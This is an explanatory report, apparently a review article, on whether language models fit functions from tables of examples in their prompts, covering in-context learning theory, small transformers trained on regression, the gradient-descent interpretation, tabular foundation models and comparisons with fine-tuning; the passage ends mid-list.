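# Do language models fit functions from tables of examples in a prompt?

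## What it would mean to fit a function from a prompt

In-context learning means that a language model uses examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no change to its weights. The examples can be rows of a table. If a user gives a chatbot thirty rows of house sizes and sale prices, then a row with the price left blank, it will often reply with a plausible price. A statistical program would estimate a relation between size and price from the thirty rows and apply it to the last one. Researchers disagree about how far a language model does anything comparable, partly over the facts and partly over what should count as fitting a function.

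### Language models, tokens and frozen weights

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words or single symbols. In the usual formulation, which Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out in *In-Context Language Learning*, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. To produce an answer, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It produces numbers the same way. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has to generate four tokens in order ("0", ".", "187", "5") to write 0.1875, as Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) point out in *Robustness is Important*.

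Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. Attention is an operation that forms weighted averages of the internal representations of earlier tokens. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) in the direction that lowers its error. Fine-tuning continues this training on new examples. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed while people use it.

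The term "in-context learning" goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples into the prompt of a frozen model, where fine-tuning would have needed thousands. In a footnote, they kept the term neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training, which is still in dispute.

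### How a table becomes text

A language model takes in text, so a table has to be written out as text before the model can use it. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) compares nine ways of doing this. One template, "The *column name* is *value*", turns a row of an income table into "The age is 42. The education is Master. The gain is 594." This is followed by a question about whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Even with no solved rows in the prompt, the models tested did better than guessing on most datasets, because their pretraining text included a great deal about how things like age and education relate to income.

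A tabular prompt contains several rows with their outputs, followed by one or more rows whose outputs the model must supply. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) uses comma-separated values for its benchmark tables, while Liu and colleagues write sentences that begin "A data point has X0". Their prompt is anonymised, meaning that neutral labels such as X0 replace meaningful column names.

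A chatbot with access to a programming tool may handle the same request by writing a regression script and running it. The script then does the fitting, and a good prediction is evidence about the model's programming ability. Both papers exclude this case, as does the rest of this report. Garnelo and Czarnecki call their setting "pure inference mode", meaning one message with all the data, one generation pass, and no tools, code execution or fine-tuning. A frozen model that solves for the coefficients line by line in its reply is harder to classify. It counts because it uses only its prompt and its weights, but its success may come more from a textbook procedure than from what the network does when it answers directly.

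### The task, stated formally

The prompt contains n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is a list of d feature values, one per column, and each y is a number (regression) or a class label (classification). An unknown function f links them, so that yᵢ = f(xᵢ), perhaps with noise added. Given a new input x, the model must output something close to f(x).

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) turned this into a definition in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each prompt uses a function and inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions. A model in-context learns the class of functions up to ε if its average error on the query, over all such prompts, is at most ε. Because this average depends on the input distribution, a model can meet the definition for one range of inputs and fail it for another. The definition doesn't specify how the model arrives at its output.

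If we hold the n rows fixed and vary only the query, the model's answers define a function of the query, whether or not the network contains anything like a formula. We can call this the function the model has fitted. Garg and colleagues plotted it for their own models and compared it with the true f. Function approximation, in this sense, means using example pairs to produce a rule that gives nearly correct outputs for other inputs.

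A more demanding standard comes from computational learning theory. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) adapts the "probably approximately correct" framework, under which a learner must, with high probability, keep its error below a set bound. De Wynter's version is stricter than the common textbook form because the bound must hold even when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the examples. The framework doesn't restrict the learner's method, so in-context learning qualifies as learning in theory, and experiments are needed to determine how well it works. De Wynter tested four language models on nine tasks and concluded that in-context learning is a fragile kind of learning.

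### A theorem with a similar name

In its best-known form, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any given continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. The weights encode the function, so a different function needs different weights. The theorem does not address fitting a function from examples in a prompt, and it gives no method for finding the weights. In-context learning instead requires one set of weights to work for many functions, with only the rows in the prompt to distinguish them.

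Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of the second kind in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*. They construct a single transformer for a whole class of functions, using a fixed set of features whose weighted sums can approximate any function in the class. The transformer's layers compute the coefficients of the sum from the examples. With enough examples and a large enough network, the error can be made as small as one likes. But Li and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand, and nobody has shown that training on internet text leads to them. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, raise this objection to approximation theorems for prompting in general.

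Hsu and Lai's own result shows how little such theorems can imply about learning. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones, provided the right "soft prompt" comes before the query. A soft prompt is a series of vectors fed directly into the network in place of words. Hsu and Lai compute it by solving systems of linear equations that involve the network's weights and samples of the target function. They therefore do the fitting when they compute the prompt, and the network can output the right values without having learned anything.

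### Three rows and a query

Take a table with two columns and three solved rows: (1, 0) gives 2, (0, 1) gives −1, and (1, 1) gives 1. The query is (1, 2). Simple rules disagree about it:

| Rule | Working | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the outputs | (2 − 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | closest row is (1, 1), at distance 1 | 1 |
| Distance-weighted average | weights 0.14, 0.37 and 0.61 on the three outputs | 0.46 |
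| Least squares | y = 2x₁ − x₂ fits all three rows exactly | 0 |

The weighted average uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h = 1, which gives a row at distance r from the query a weight of exp(−r²/2h²). A very small h would give the nearest neighbour's value, 1, and a very large h would give the mean, 0.67.

An answer of 0 would suggest that the model used the linear rule, and an answer of 1 that it copied the output of the nearest row, but neither would be conclusive. The nearest row is also the last, so a model that repeated the most recent output would answer 1 too. Reordering the rows so that the nearest one isn't last would distinguish these two explanations. The three rows alone don't make 0 the correct answer, because the function 2x₁ − x₂ + x₂(x₂ − 1) also fits them and gives 2 at the query. Preferring the linear rule requires a prior, an expectation about the relation that every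 fitting method has before any examples are given.

The location of the query also matters. At (1, 2), the second value is outside the range of the examples, so the rules give predictions that are far apart. At (0.9, 0.1), the nearest neighbour gives 2 and least squares gives 1.7, a difference that noise in an experiment could easily hide. A single query is weak evidence wherever it is. For their tasks with two columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the model 60 labelled points and asked for the class at each of 400 points on a grid, which was enough to map its decisions and compare them with those of conventional methods.

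### Copying neighbours is also a way to fit

The nearest-neighbour rule both matches patterns and fits functions, so the two are not the opposites that critics of language models often take them to be. The rule predicts the output of the most similar example (1-NN), or a vote or average over the k most similar (k-NN), which looks like the crudest sort of matching. Garg and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a consistent estimator for their linear problem, meaning that its predictions approach the truth as examples accumulate, though it is far less efficient there than least squares.

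The distance-weighted average in the table is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method. Hsu and Lai make their random transformer compute this estimator, which is a natural fit because attention already takes weighted averages. If all we know about f is that it does not change too abruptly, the estimator's error shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The squared error shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, α measures smoothness, and d is the number of directions in which the inputs really vary (it can be smaller than the number of columns). With α = 1, halving the squared error takes four times as many examples when d = 2 and 512 times as many when d = 16.

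A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that sets how strongly outputs at nearby inputs are related. If the kernel falls off quickly with distance, the process also predicts mainly from nearby examples, and statisticians regard it as a respectable method of regression. So evidence that a language model predicts from nearby rows is evidence about which approximation it makes. It leaves open whether the model could also find a global relation such as y = 2x₁ − x₂. The query (3, 0) can test this, because the linear rule gives 6 there, while no average of the outputs 2, −1 and 1 can exceed 2.

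### Other explanations for a correct answer

A model may predict a label correctly because it memorised the label in training, without using the rows in the prompt. Well-known practice tables, such as the iris flower measurements, have appeared with their labels in textbooks and code repositories for decades. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce specific rows or labels from such a table. Contamination, the presence of test data in the training data, makes memorisation possible. A model relying on memorised rows should do well on public tables and badly on new ones of the same difficulty.

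In retrieval, the prompt cues knowledge or skills from pretraining, and the model infers no new relation. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024), which places in-context learning on a spectrum between learning and retrieval, gives the example of number pairs that a prompt identifies as years and world population. A model can answer from what it has absorbed about population growth, making little use of the pairs. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a theoretical version of this idea. It assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that a frozen model can then learn those tasks efficiently from examples in the prompt. In this setting, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it. If a model relies on retrieval, it should do well with few or no examples, depend strongly on informative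 column names, and have trouble with any table that goes against common knowledge.

The model could also base its answer on surface properties of the text, such as the last output, the most frequent output, the look of the digits, or the layout. This is close to de Wynter's interpretation that models exploit statistical regularities of the prompt instead of relations among the features. If that is right, reformatting the table without changing its values should change the predictions.

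If a model fits a function, whether local or global, we should mostly see the opposite. Its predictions should stay accurate on new tables and after reformatting, and they should depend on how inputs are paired with outputs. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A model might retrieve the expectation that relations are roughly linear and then estimate the slopes from the rows, much as a human analyst would.

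### Five tests

Experimenters use five main tests to tell these explanations apart. None is decisive alone, and a learner can fail any one of them for legitimate reasons.

1. *Accuracy on functions the model cannot have seen.* Liu and colleagues draw ten coefficients at random and compute outputs from them, so their table did not exist when the models trained. For a transformer that they trained themselves on random linear functions of 20 inputs, Garg and colleagues could put a number on what memory would achieve. The network met 32 million functions in training, and the best match among those would have left an error of about 0.2. With 40 examples its actual error was below 0.001. Novelty comes in degrees, however. Fresh coefficients do not make linearity a new idea, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) accordingly asks how success depends on the relation between the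 new task and the tasks in training.

2. *Error that falls as examples are added.* Without noise, 20 examples are enough for least squares to pin down 20 coefficients exactly, so there is a known curve to compare with. If the examples only identify a familiar task, the curve should flatten early. A handful of rows may be too few to tell: average accuracy in de Wynter's experiments peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and 100 was the most on offer. A flat curve is harmless, on the other hand, if the error has already come down to the level of the noise.

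3. *Following examples that contradict prior knowledge.* Suppose the rows show used cars gaining value with every mile. A fitted function goes along with that and retrieval does not. Shuffling the outputs among the rows is a related check, since it destroys the relation and leaves everything else in place. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer trained for a classification task scored 78.3 percent normally and 49.6 percent with shuffled labels, which is chance. Resistance to contradiction is not always a fault. Three odd rows should not overturn a well-founded belief about car prices, though a hundred consistent ones probably should.

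4. *Indifference to row order and arbitrary names.* Least squares returns the same relation however one sorts the rows, and it has no access to the column names. The small transformer just mentioned did equally well (78.2 percent) without the signals that mark position in the sequence. With names, everything depends on which ones change. A sensible learner makes use of a column called "smoker" when predicting insurance costs, so losing accuracy without that name is no defect. Switching from "X0" to "First_Variable", as Liu and colleagues do, removes no information and ought to change nothing. Order has a legitimate influence on some training procedures: a neural network that learns by gradient descent ends up slightly different when its examples arrive in a different sequence. The useful comparison is therefore between the size of a language model's shift and the small shifts of conventional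 methods.

5. *Performance that holds with more columns and away from the examples.* Garg and colleagues placed the examples in one region, defined by the signs of the inputs, and the query in another, and their transformer still predicted reasonably well. This is the test on which local and global rules differ most. A nearest-neighbour rule needs many more examples as the inputs vary in more directions, and far from all of them it can only repeat the outputs it has. Failure here counts against the model having found the global relation. It does not show that the model fitted nothing.

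## What transformers trained for the task can compute

Nobody knows everything in a chatbot's pretraining text, so it is hard to rule out that the text included a given function. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch only on example pairs. They then know every function used in training, and for simple functions they also know the best prediction any method could make.

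### Training on random functions

Most later work copies the set-up of Garg and colleagues. For each training sequence, they drew 20 random coefficients w, which define a linear function y = w·x (the sum of 20 input numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient). They computed this function at random inputs and had a transformer predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. They trained the transformer by gradient descent to reduce the squared error of its predictions. After 500,000 updates, each on 64 new sequences, they froze the weights and tested the transformer on new functions.

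The network has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only 9.5 million parameters. It has never processed text. It takes in vectors of 20 numbers and outputs a single number, whereas a chatbot takes in and outputs tokens.

Garg and colleagues scaled the errors so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Their network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, enough for least squares to be exact, and 0.0006 with 40. Averaging the nearest neighbours gave far larger errors. With fewer than 20 examples, many linear functions fit perfectly, and least squares by convention picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The network's predictions followed that choice. When the researchers held the examples fixed and moved the query slightly, the predictions changed in almost exactly the direction that the true coefficients (or the part of them that the examples reveal) would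 imply.

For functions of 50 inputs, the error barely fell in 500,000 training steps unless training began with functions of five inputs and worked up to 50. So a transformer may be able to represent a good fitting method but not learn it.

Garg and colleagues trained further transformers on three other kinds of function, all with 20 inputs:

| Kind of function | Examples | Transformer's error | Conventional method's error |
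|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only three coefficients not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision tree, four levels deep | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (same network, trained on the examples) |

Lasso is a form of least squares that favours coefficients of zero, and XGBoost is a popular program that adds up many small decision trees. The transformer's large win on trees comes partly from its training on a huge number of trees of exactly this shape, in which every split depends on whether an input is positive. XGBoost did not have this information. When the experimenters gave it only the signs of the inputs, its error halved to 0.31. The transformer's error was still much lower, but it had also learned how the experimenters generate the values in the tree.

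### Inputs unlike those in training

A network that computed least squares would stay accurate on unusual inputs, and the linear network does on some of them. In the earlier test, where the query came from a different region than the examples, its error at 40 examples was 0.004, which a nearest-neighbour method could not have matched. When noise was added to the outputs, its error had a local peak where the number of examples was close to the number of inputs to the function, as the error of least squares does. Its training included no noisy outputs, so this resemblance is hard to explain unless the network does a similar calculation.

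Changing the scale of the inputs raised the error far more. Tripling them raised it from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Least squares would have given a perfect answer in both cases. Tripling the coefficients, which makes the outputs larger but leaves the inputs unchanged, raised the error only to 0.028. When the inputs varied a lot in some directions and little in others, the network did about as well as least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. The network had learned a good approximation to least squares for inputs of roughly the usual size and spread.

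### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The network's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain the coefficients of a particular prompt's function. The network has to compute those coefficients in its activations, the temporary numbers it produces while processing the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this that is simple enough to check by hand.

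Start with ordinary gradient descent. We want coefficients w that make the squared error on the examples small:

E(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this error is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. One step with learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient from w. If we start from w = 0, every w·xᵢ is zero, and the step gives

w₁ = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for the new row is then

w₁·x_query = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

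An attention layer multiplies each token's representation by fixed matrices to get a "key" and a "value". It also computes a "query" for the token it is updating. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, then adds up the values, weighted by these dot products. Standard attention first applies a function called softmax to the dot products, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Linear attention skips this step and uses the dot products directly as weights.

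Suppose each token holds one row, with its inputs xᵢ and its output yᵢ, and the last token holds x_query and a zero in place of its output. If the matrices are chosen so that the key is xᵢ, the query vector is x_query and the value is η yᵢ, the layer adds Σ η yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query) to that zero. This is the same expression as before, so the layer outputs the prediction after one step of gradient descent without explicitly computing w₁.

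We can try this on the three rows from the previous section, where (1, 0) gives 2, (0, 1) gives −1, (1, 1) gives 1, and the query is (1, 2). The dot products with the query are 1, 2 and 3. With η = 0.4, the layer predicts 0.4 × (2×1 − 1×2 + 1×3) = 1.2. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide their learning rate by the number of rows. Here 0.4 is the rate after that division.)

For a second step, the layer also has to update the example rows. It subtracts from each stored output the part that w₁ already accounts for, which leaves the residuals. The next layer does the same calculation on the residuals and adds the result to the prediction:

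| Layer | Outputs stored for the three rows | Change to the prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, 1 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8, −1, −0.2 | −0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.56, −0.52, 0.04 | −0.144 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.32, −0.328, −0.008 | −0.144 | 0.192 |

After ten layers the prediction is about 0.009, close to the least-squares answer of 0.

Linear attention skips the softmax, so its weights don't have to sum to 1. This lets one linear layer predict 3.6 for the other test query from the previous section, (3, 0), which is partway to the least-squares answer of 6. A single softmax layer that only averages the stored outputs can't predict more than 2.

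The arithmetic may also explain the trouble with rescaled inputs. A learning rate only suits inputs of a certain size. For these three rows, any rate above 2/3 makes the steps overshoot by more and more, and tripling the inputs would divide that limit by nine. If a network stores something like a learning rate in its weights, it cannot adjust the rate when a prompt contains much larger numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the error of their one-layer networks rose outside the training range just as it did for gradient descent with a fixed rate.

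### What the trained networks do

These weights are hand-built, like those in the theorem by Li and colleagues. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Its weights also matched the hand-built ones, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output. Averaging the two sets of weights did not increase the error, which is strong evidence that this small network takes a gradient step.

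Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a faster variant, in which each layer also transforms the inputs to correct for their uneven spread. Networks with standard softmax attention also learned the task, but matched gradient descent less closely.

The construction assumes that each token holds a whole row, both input and output, but in text these are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on sequences in which inputs and outputs alternate. Its final error matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Just before the error dropped, the first layer had become sensitive to the token that follows each input. They interpret this to mean that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer does the fitting.

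Larger standard transformers seem to go beyond gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of various depths on linear functions of eight inputs. Of the methods they compared, one gradient step best matched the predictions of one-layer networks, though not very closely. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, best matched networks with two to four layers. With eight or more layers, the predictions agreed with least squares.

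They then added noise to the outputs, which makes the best possible predictor ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true coefficients. At every noise level they tried, the penalty that best described the network's predictions was the optimal one. A network that had only learned some way of fitting a line through the points would not be expected to match the optimal penalty.

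Many procedures produce the least-squares answer, so matching predictions can't identify which algorithm a transformer uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read certain quantities from a trained transformer's activations.

The probes could recover Σ yᵢ xᵢ, the sum from the derivation above, from about the seventh layer, and the least-squares coefficients from about the twelfth. They did much worse at recovering such sums from a control network trained on a single fixed function, which it didn't have to infer from examples. The order fits both gradient descent and an exact solution, since both use that sum first. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether ordinary language models do anything like gradient descent.

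### How many functions the network has seen

Garg and colleagues used new coefficients in every training sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of M linear functions and trained on only those (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Each function took eight inputs, the outputs were noisy, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples.

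This gives a network two possible strategies. It can store the M functions and check which of them fit the prompt, or it can use ridge regression, which works for any linear function. The ideal version of the first strategy weights each stored function w by exp(−Σ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, and averages them. Functions that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. Storing works better on the M training functions and ridge regression works better on new ones, so the two strategies are easy to tell apart.

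With up to about 64 training functions, the networks behaved like the storing strategy: they were excellent on those functions and poor on new ones. As the number of functions grew, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more training on the same functions made a network more like the storing strategy. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression and good at new functions, even though storing would still have given a lower training error.

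The threshold only about doubled each time the experimenters doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32. A much smaller network switched earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, perhaps because it could store less. These numbers don't apply to chatbots. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

### New coefficients and new kinds of function

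The new functions in that experiment were all linear. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on kinds of function that had not appeared in their training. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on all three.

Each transformer did well on the kind of function it was trained on. On other kinds, with enough examples, its error approached that of a model of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data much as linear regression would, fitting good linear coefficients to the examples but missing the curve.

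Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on functions computed by neural networks could also fit linear functions, with an error of 0.01 at 100 examples. This is only an apparent exception, because linear functions are a special case of the functions it had trained on. The networks use units that output max(0, z), and two such units can produce a linear function: w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x).

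Wang and colleagues then trained a transformer on all three kinds together and tested it on four more, including cubic and square-root functions. Its error stayed close to that of whichever single-kind transformer did best on the test. They call this a low-test-error preference and prove a version of it for mixtures of linear tasks. As examples are added to the prompt, the weight on one training task grows relative to another's if it predicts those examples better and its typical inputs are more similar to the inputs in the prompt. "Test error" here means error on the solved examples in the prompt, so the network doesn't need the answer it is trying to predict.

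This narrows the disagreement about fitting and retrieval. These networks infer coefficients that were not in their training data, which is more than looking up a known relation. But they choose functions from families learned in training. Statistical software also works within a family set beforehand, and fits a straight line to curved data if the user asks for a linear regression. How much this limits a chatbot depends on how many families it learned in pretraining.

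### Theory for curved functions

A transformer can fit curves if it first computes suitable features. In the construction by Li and colleagues from the previous section, the features are fixed and the layers find their coefficients. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how attention can also build the features, mainly for functions of one input x.

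Their early layers multiply stored numbers together to produce v(x) = (1, x, x², …, x^d) for every example and for the query. A final linear attention layer then outputs

(1/n) Σ yᵢ v(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ v(x_query)

This is the gradient step from above, with powers of x instead of x and the matrix S⁻¹ instead of a single learning rate. S is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. With enough examples, the output approaches that of polynomial regression. The same method works for splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces.

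The matrix S is stored in the network's weights, so it reflects the distribution of the training inputs. If a prompt's inputs come from a different distribution, S is the wrong matrix, and adding examples to the prompt doesn't correct it. The proof therefore covers new functions only when their inputs come from the training distribution, which is also the case in which the trained networks of Garg and colleagues did best.

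The bound on the average squared error has two parts, apart from any error in approximating the function by a polynomial. The first shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the prompt. The second scales like √(n/L), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the number of training prompts. If the prompts double in length, it therefore takes about twice as many training prompts to keep the second part constant. In experiments with polynomials of degree four, the error fell faster with L than the bound requires. Networks with standard softmax attention did about as well as the architecture in the proof, while purely linear attention improved more slowly.

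Liu, Tan and colleagues (*In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, 2025) prove that transformers trained on enough classification tasks can estimate class probabilities at the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors. Under suitable assumptions, they prove the same for plain multilayer networks without attention, so fitting functions from a prompt doesn't seem to depend on anything unique to transformers.

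### Transformers that fit real tables

Tabular foundation models apply this training method to practical data. Their developers generate a vast number of synthetic tables, each with its own random relation between the columns, and train a transformer to predict hidden outputs. The trained network can then predict missing outputs in a user's real table. The best-known families, TabPFN and TabICL, predict purely in context, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes. TabPFN v2 trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets and handles tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Tabular Machine Learning* on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota.

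The usual benchmark is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up and continue to update. It has 51 datasets, each with between 748 and 150,000 rows, and rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a method that leads another by 200 points is expected to win about three in four comparisons between them.

*TabICLv2* (2026) gives the clearest result for a frozen network. Without tuning, the model outperformed RealTabPFN-2.5 on TabArena, even though RealTabPFN-2.5 was tuned, further trained on real data and run as an ensemble of several copies. TabICLv2 also had the best average rank on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets (4.66, against 5.11 for RealTabPFN-2.5). Its developers partly credit the diversity of their synthetic tables, which fits the findings of Raventós and colleagues.

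Newer models have since done better. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a variant that spends extra computation on each prediction leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points. It also beats AutoGluon, an ensemble of many methods tuned for four hours, by more than 100. In November 2026 Amazon announced that its own model led the single models on TabArena. The model was trained on an expanded mix of synthetic data, according to *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026).

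Developers report most of these scores themselves. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models*, in the newsletter Mindful Modeler (2026), notes that researchers from TabPFN's lab are involved in TabArena, but says there is no sign of anything improper. Results from elsewhere are a bit more mixed. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that tabular foundation models were the strongest family overall. Tree-based methods and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive, and often did better when computing time was limited.

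There is now little doubt that a transformer can fit real tables as well as the best conventional methods without changing its weights. One such transformer, TabPFN, has reached the top of the rankings despite flaws such as some sensitivity to the order in which a table is arranged.

### From vectors to text

Developers trained all these networks entirely on examples followed by queries, using functions they had chosen. A language model trains on text of every kind, and tables of numbers are a small part of it. It also has to recover numerical values from digits before it can multiply them. Garg and colleagues therefore left open how far large language models fit functions the way their small networks do. The experiments establish what the architecture can compute, but they don't establish whether pretraining on text leads to the same ability.

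*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) compared models at predicting how companies' earnings would change in the next year. Google's TabFM, which was trained on synthetic tables, was faster and more accurate than an open-weight language model fine-tuned for the task. This suggests that the kind of training matters. But the result is only weak evidence of how a frozen chatbot would do with the same rows, because it comes from a single task and the language model had the advantage of fine-tuning.

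Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, on a task it had almost certainly never seen. A random linear rule assigned each word to one of ten label words, based on the vector that represents the word inside the model. With up to about 1,000 examples, accuracy stayed near 10 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy was far higher when the prompt instead repeated the same ten pairs, so that the model only had to copy. A small transformer trained for the random-rule task could do it.

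The failure is informative about this model, but the test is hard. The vectors in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so 1,000 examples leave most of a linear rule undetermined. Also, nothing in a list of apparently unrelated words suggests that the task involves geometry, whereas a table of numbers at least looks like a regression problem.

Further training can close part of the gap. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot with about seven billion parameters, on synthetic tables written as text. They generated the tables from millions of random causal models, and at first trained the chatbot to imitate a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. After all this training, its accuracy on new classification tables rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024, and reached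 about the level of a random forest. It also kept its general abilities as a chatbot. Writing a table as text therefore doesn't prevent a language model from classifying about as well as a random forest. The large improvement also suggests that text pretraining had left this model well short of what its architecture could do.

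## Learning in the prompt compared with training the weights

A user who has thirty rows of examples with known answers can put them in a language model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, and small transformers trained on regression problems can do something close to gradient descent while they process a prompt. Several researchers have therefore proposed that ordinary language models learn from a prompt by a kind of internal fine-tuning. If they are right, we could learn a lot about tabular prompts from the theory of gradient descent.

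### Five differences in kind

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again, whereas a prompt changes only the temporary activations. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. According to the paper, a transformer's attention layers adapt to every new token, while its feedforward layers, which process each token separately and store knowledge from pretraining, do not change.

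Fine-tuning also usually goes through the same examples many times, while a network processes a prompt once (although each of its layers could in principle do a step of learning). Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models for up to 50 passes, and Llama-3 models typically did best after 37. Performance got worse when they repeated the examples in a prompt.

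The order of examples matters more in a prompt than in gradient descent, where it has at most a slight effect. In most language models, each token's representation depends only on earlier tokens, so reordering the rows changes the whole computation. Early examples can also have a lasting influence. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, gave small purpose-trained transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were. Adding more quadratic examples improved the predictions, with diminishing returns. This is only partly a fault, since least squares would also do badly if it treated all the rows as one dataset.

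Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, before the model is used, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. If the examples are in the prompt instead, the model has to process them when it is used. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the comparisons. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window.

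Finally, fine-tuning can change a model's prior, which is what it expects in every later prompt, as MachineLearningLM's extra training on synthetic tables did. A prompt leaves that prior unchanged but can outweigh it. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The task could be to name the capital or the largest city. Adding Australia and Sydney would favour the largest city.

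A Bayesian learner would multiply its odds on each task by how well the task fits each new example. If the odds are 100 to 1 against the right task and each example favours it by a factor of three, five examples make it the more likely one, because 3⁵ = 243. In a related result, Tong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the influence of instructions in a prompt shrinks exponentially as examples are added, unless different examples come with different wrong instructions.

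### Two versions of the gradient-descent claim

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second, stronger claim is that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights and that the equivalence holds for every well-defined task.

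The work of von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues supports only the claim about what is possible, because they built weights by hand or trained networks on the same kind of problem they used for testing.

Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built weights look nothing like those of real models:

- **Zeros.** In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.
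- **Step size.** The construction divides the learning rate by the number of examples. But the weights are fixed before anyone writes a prompt, so they can't contain that number.
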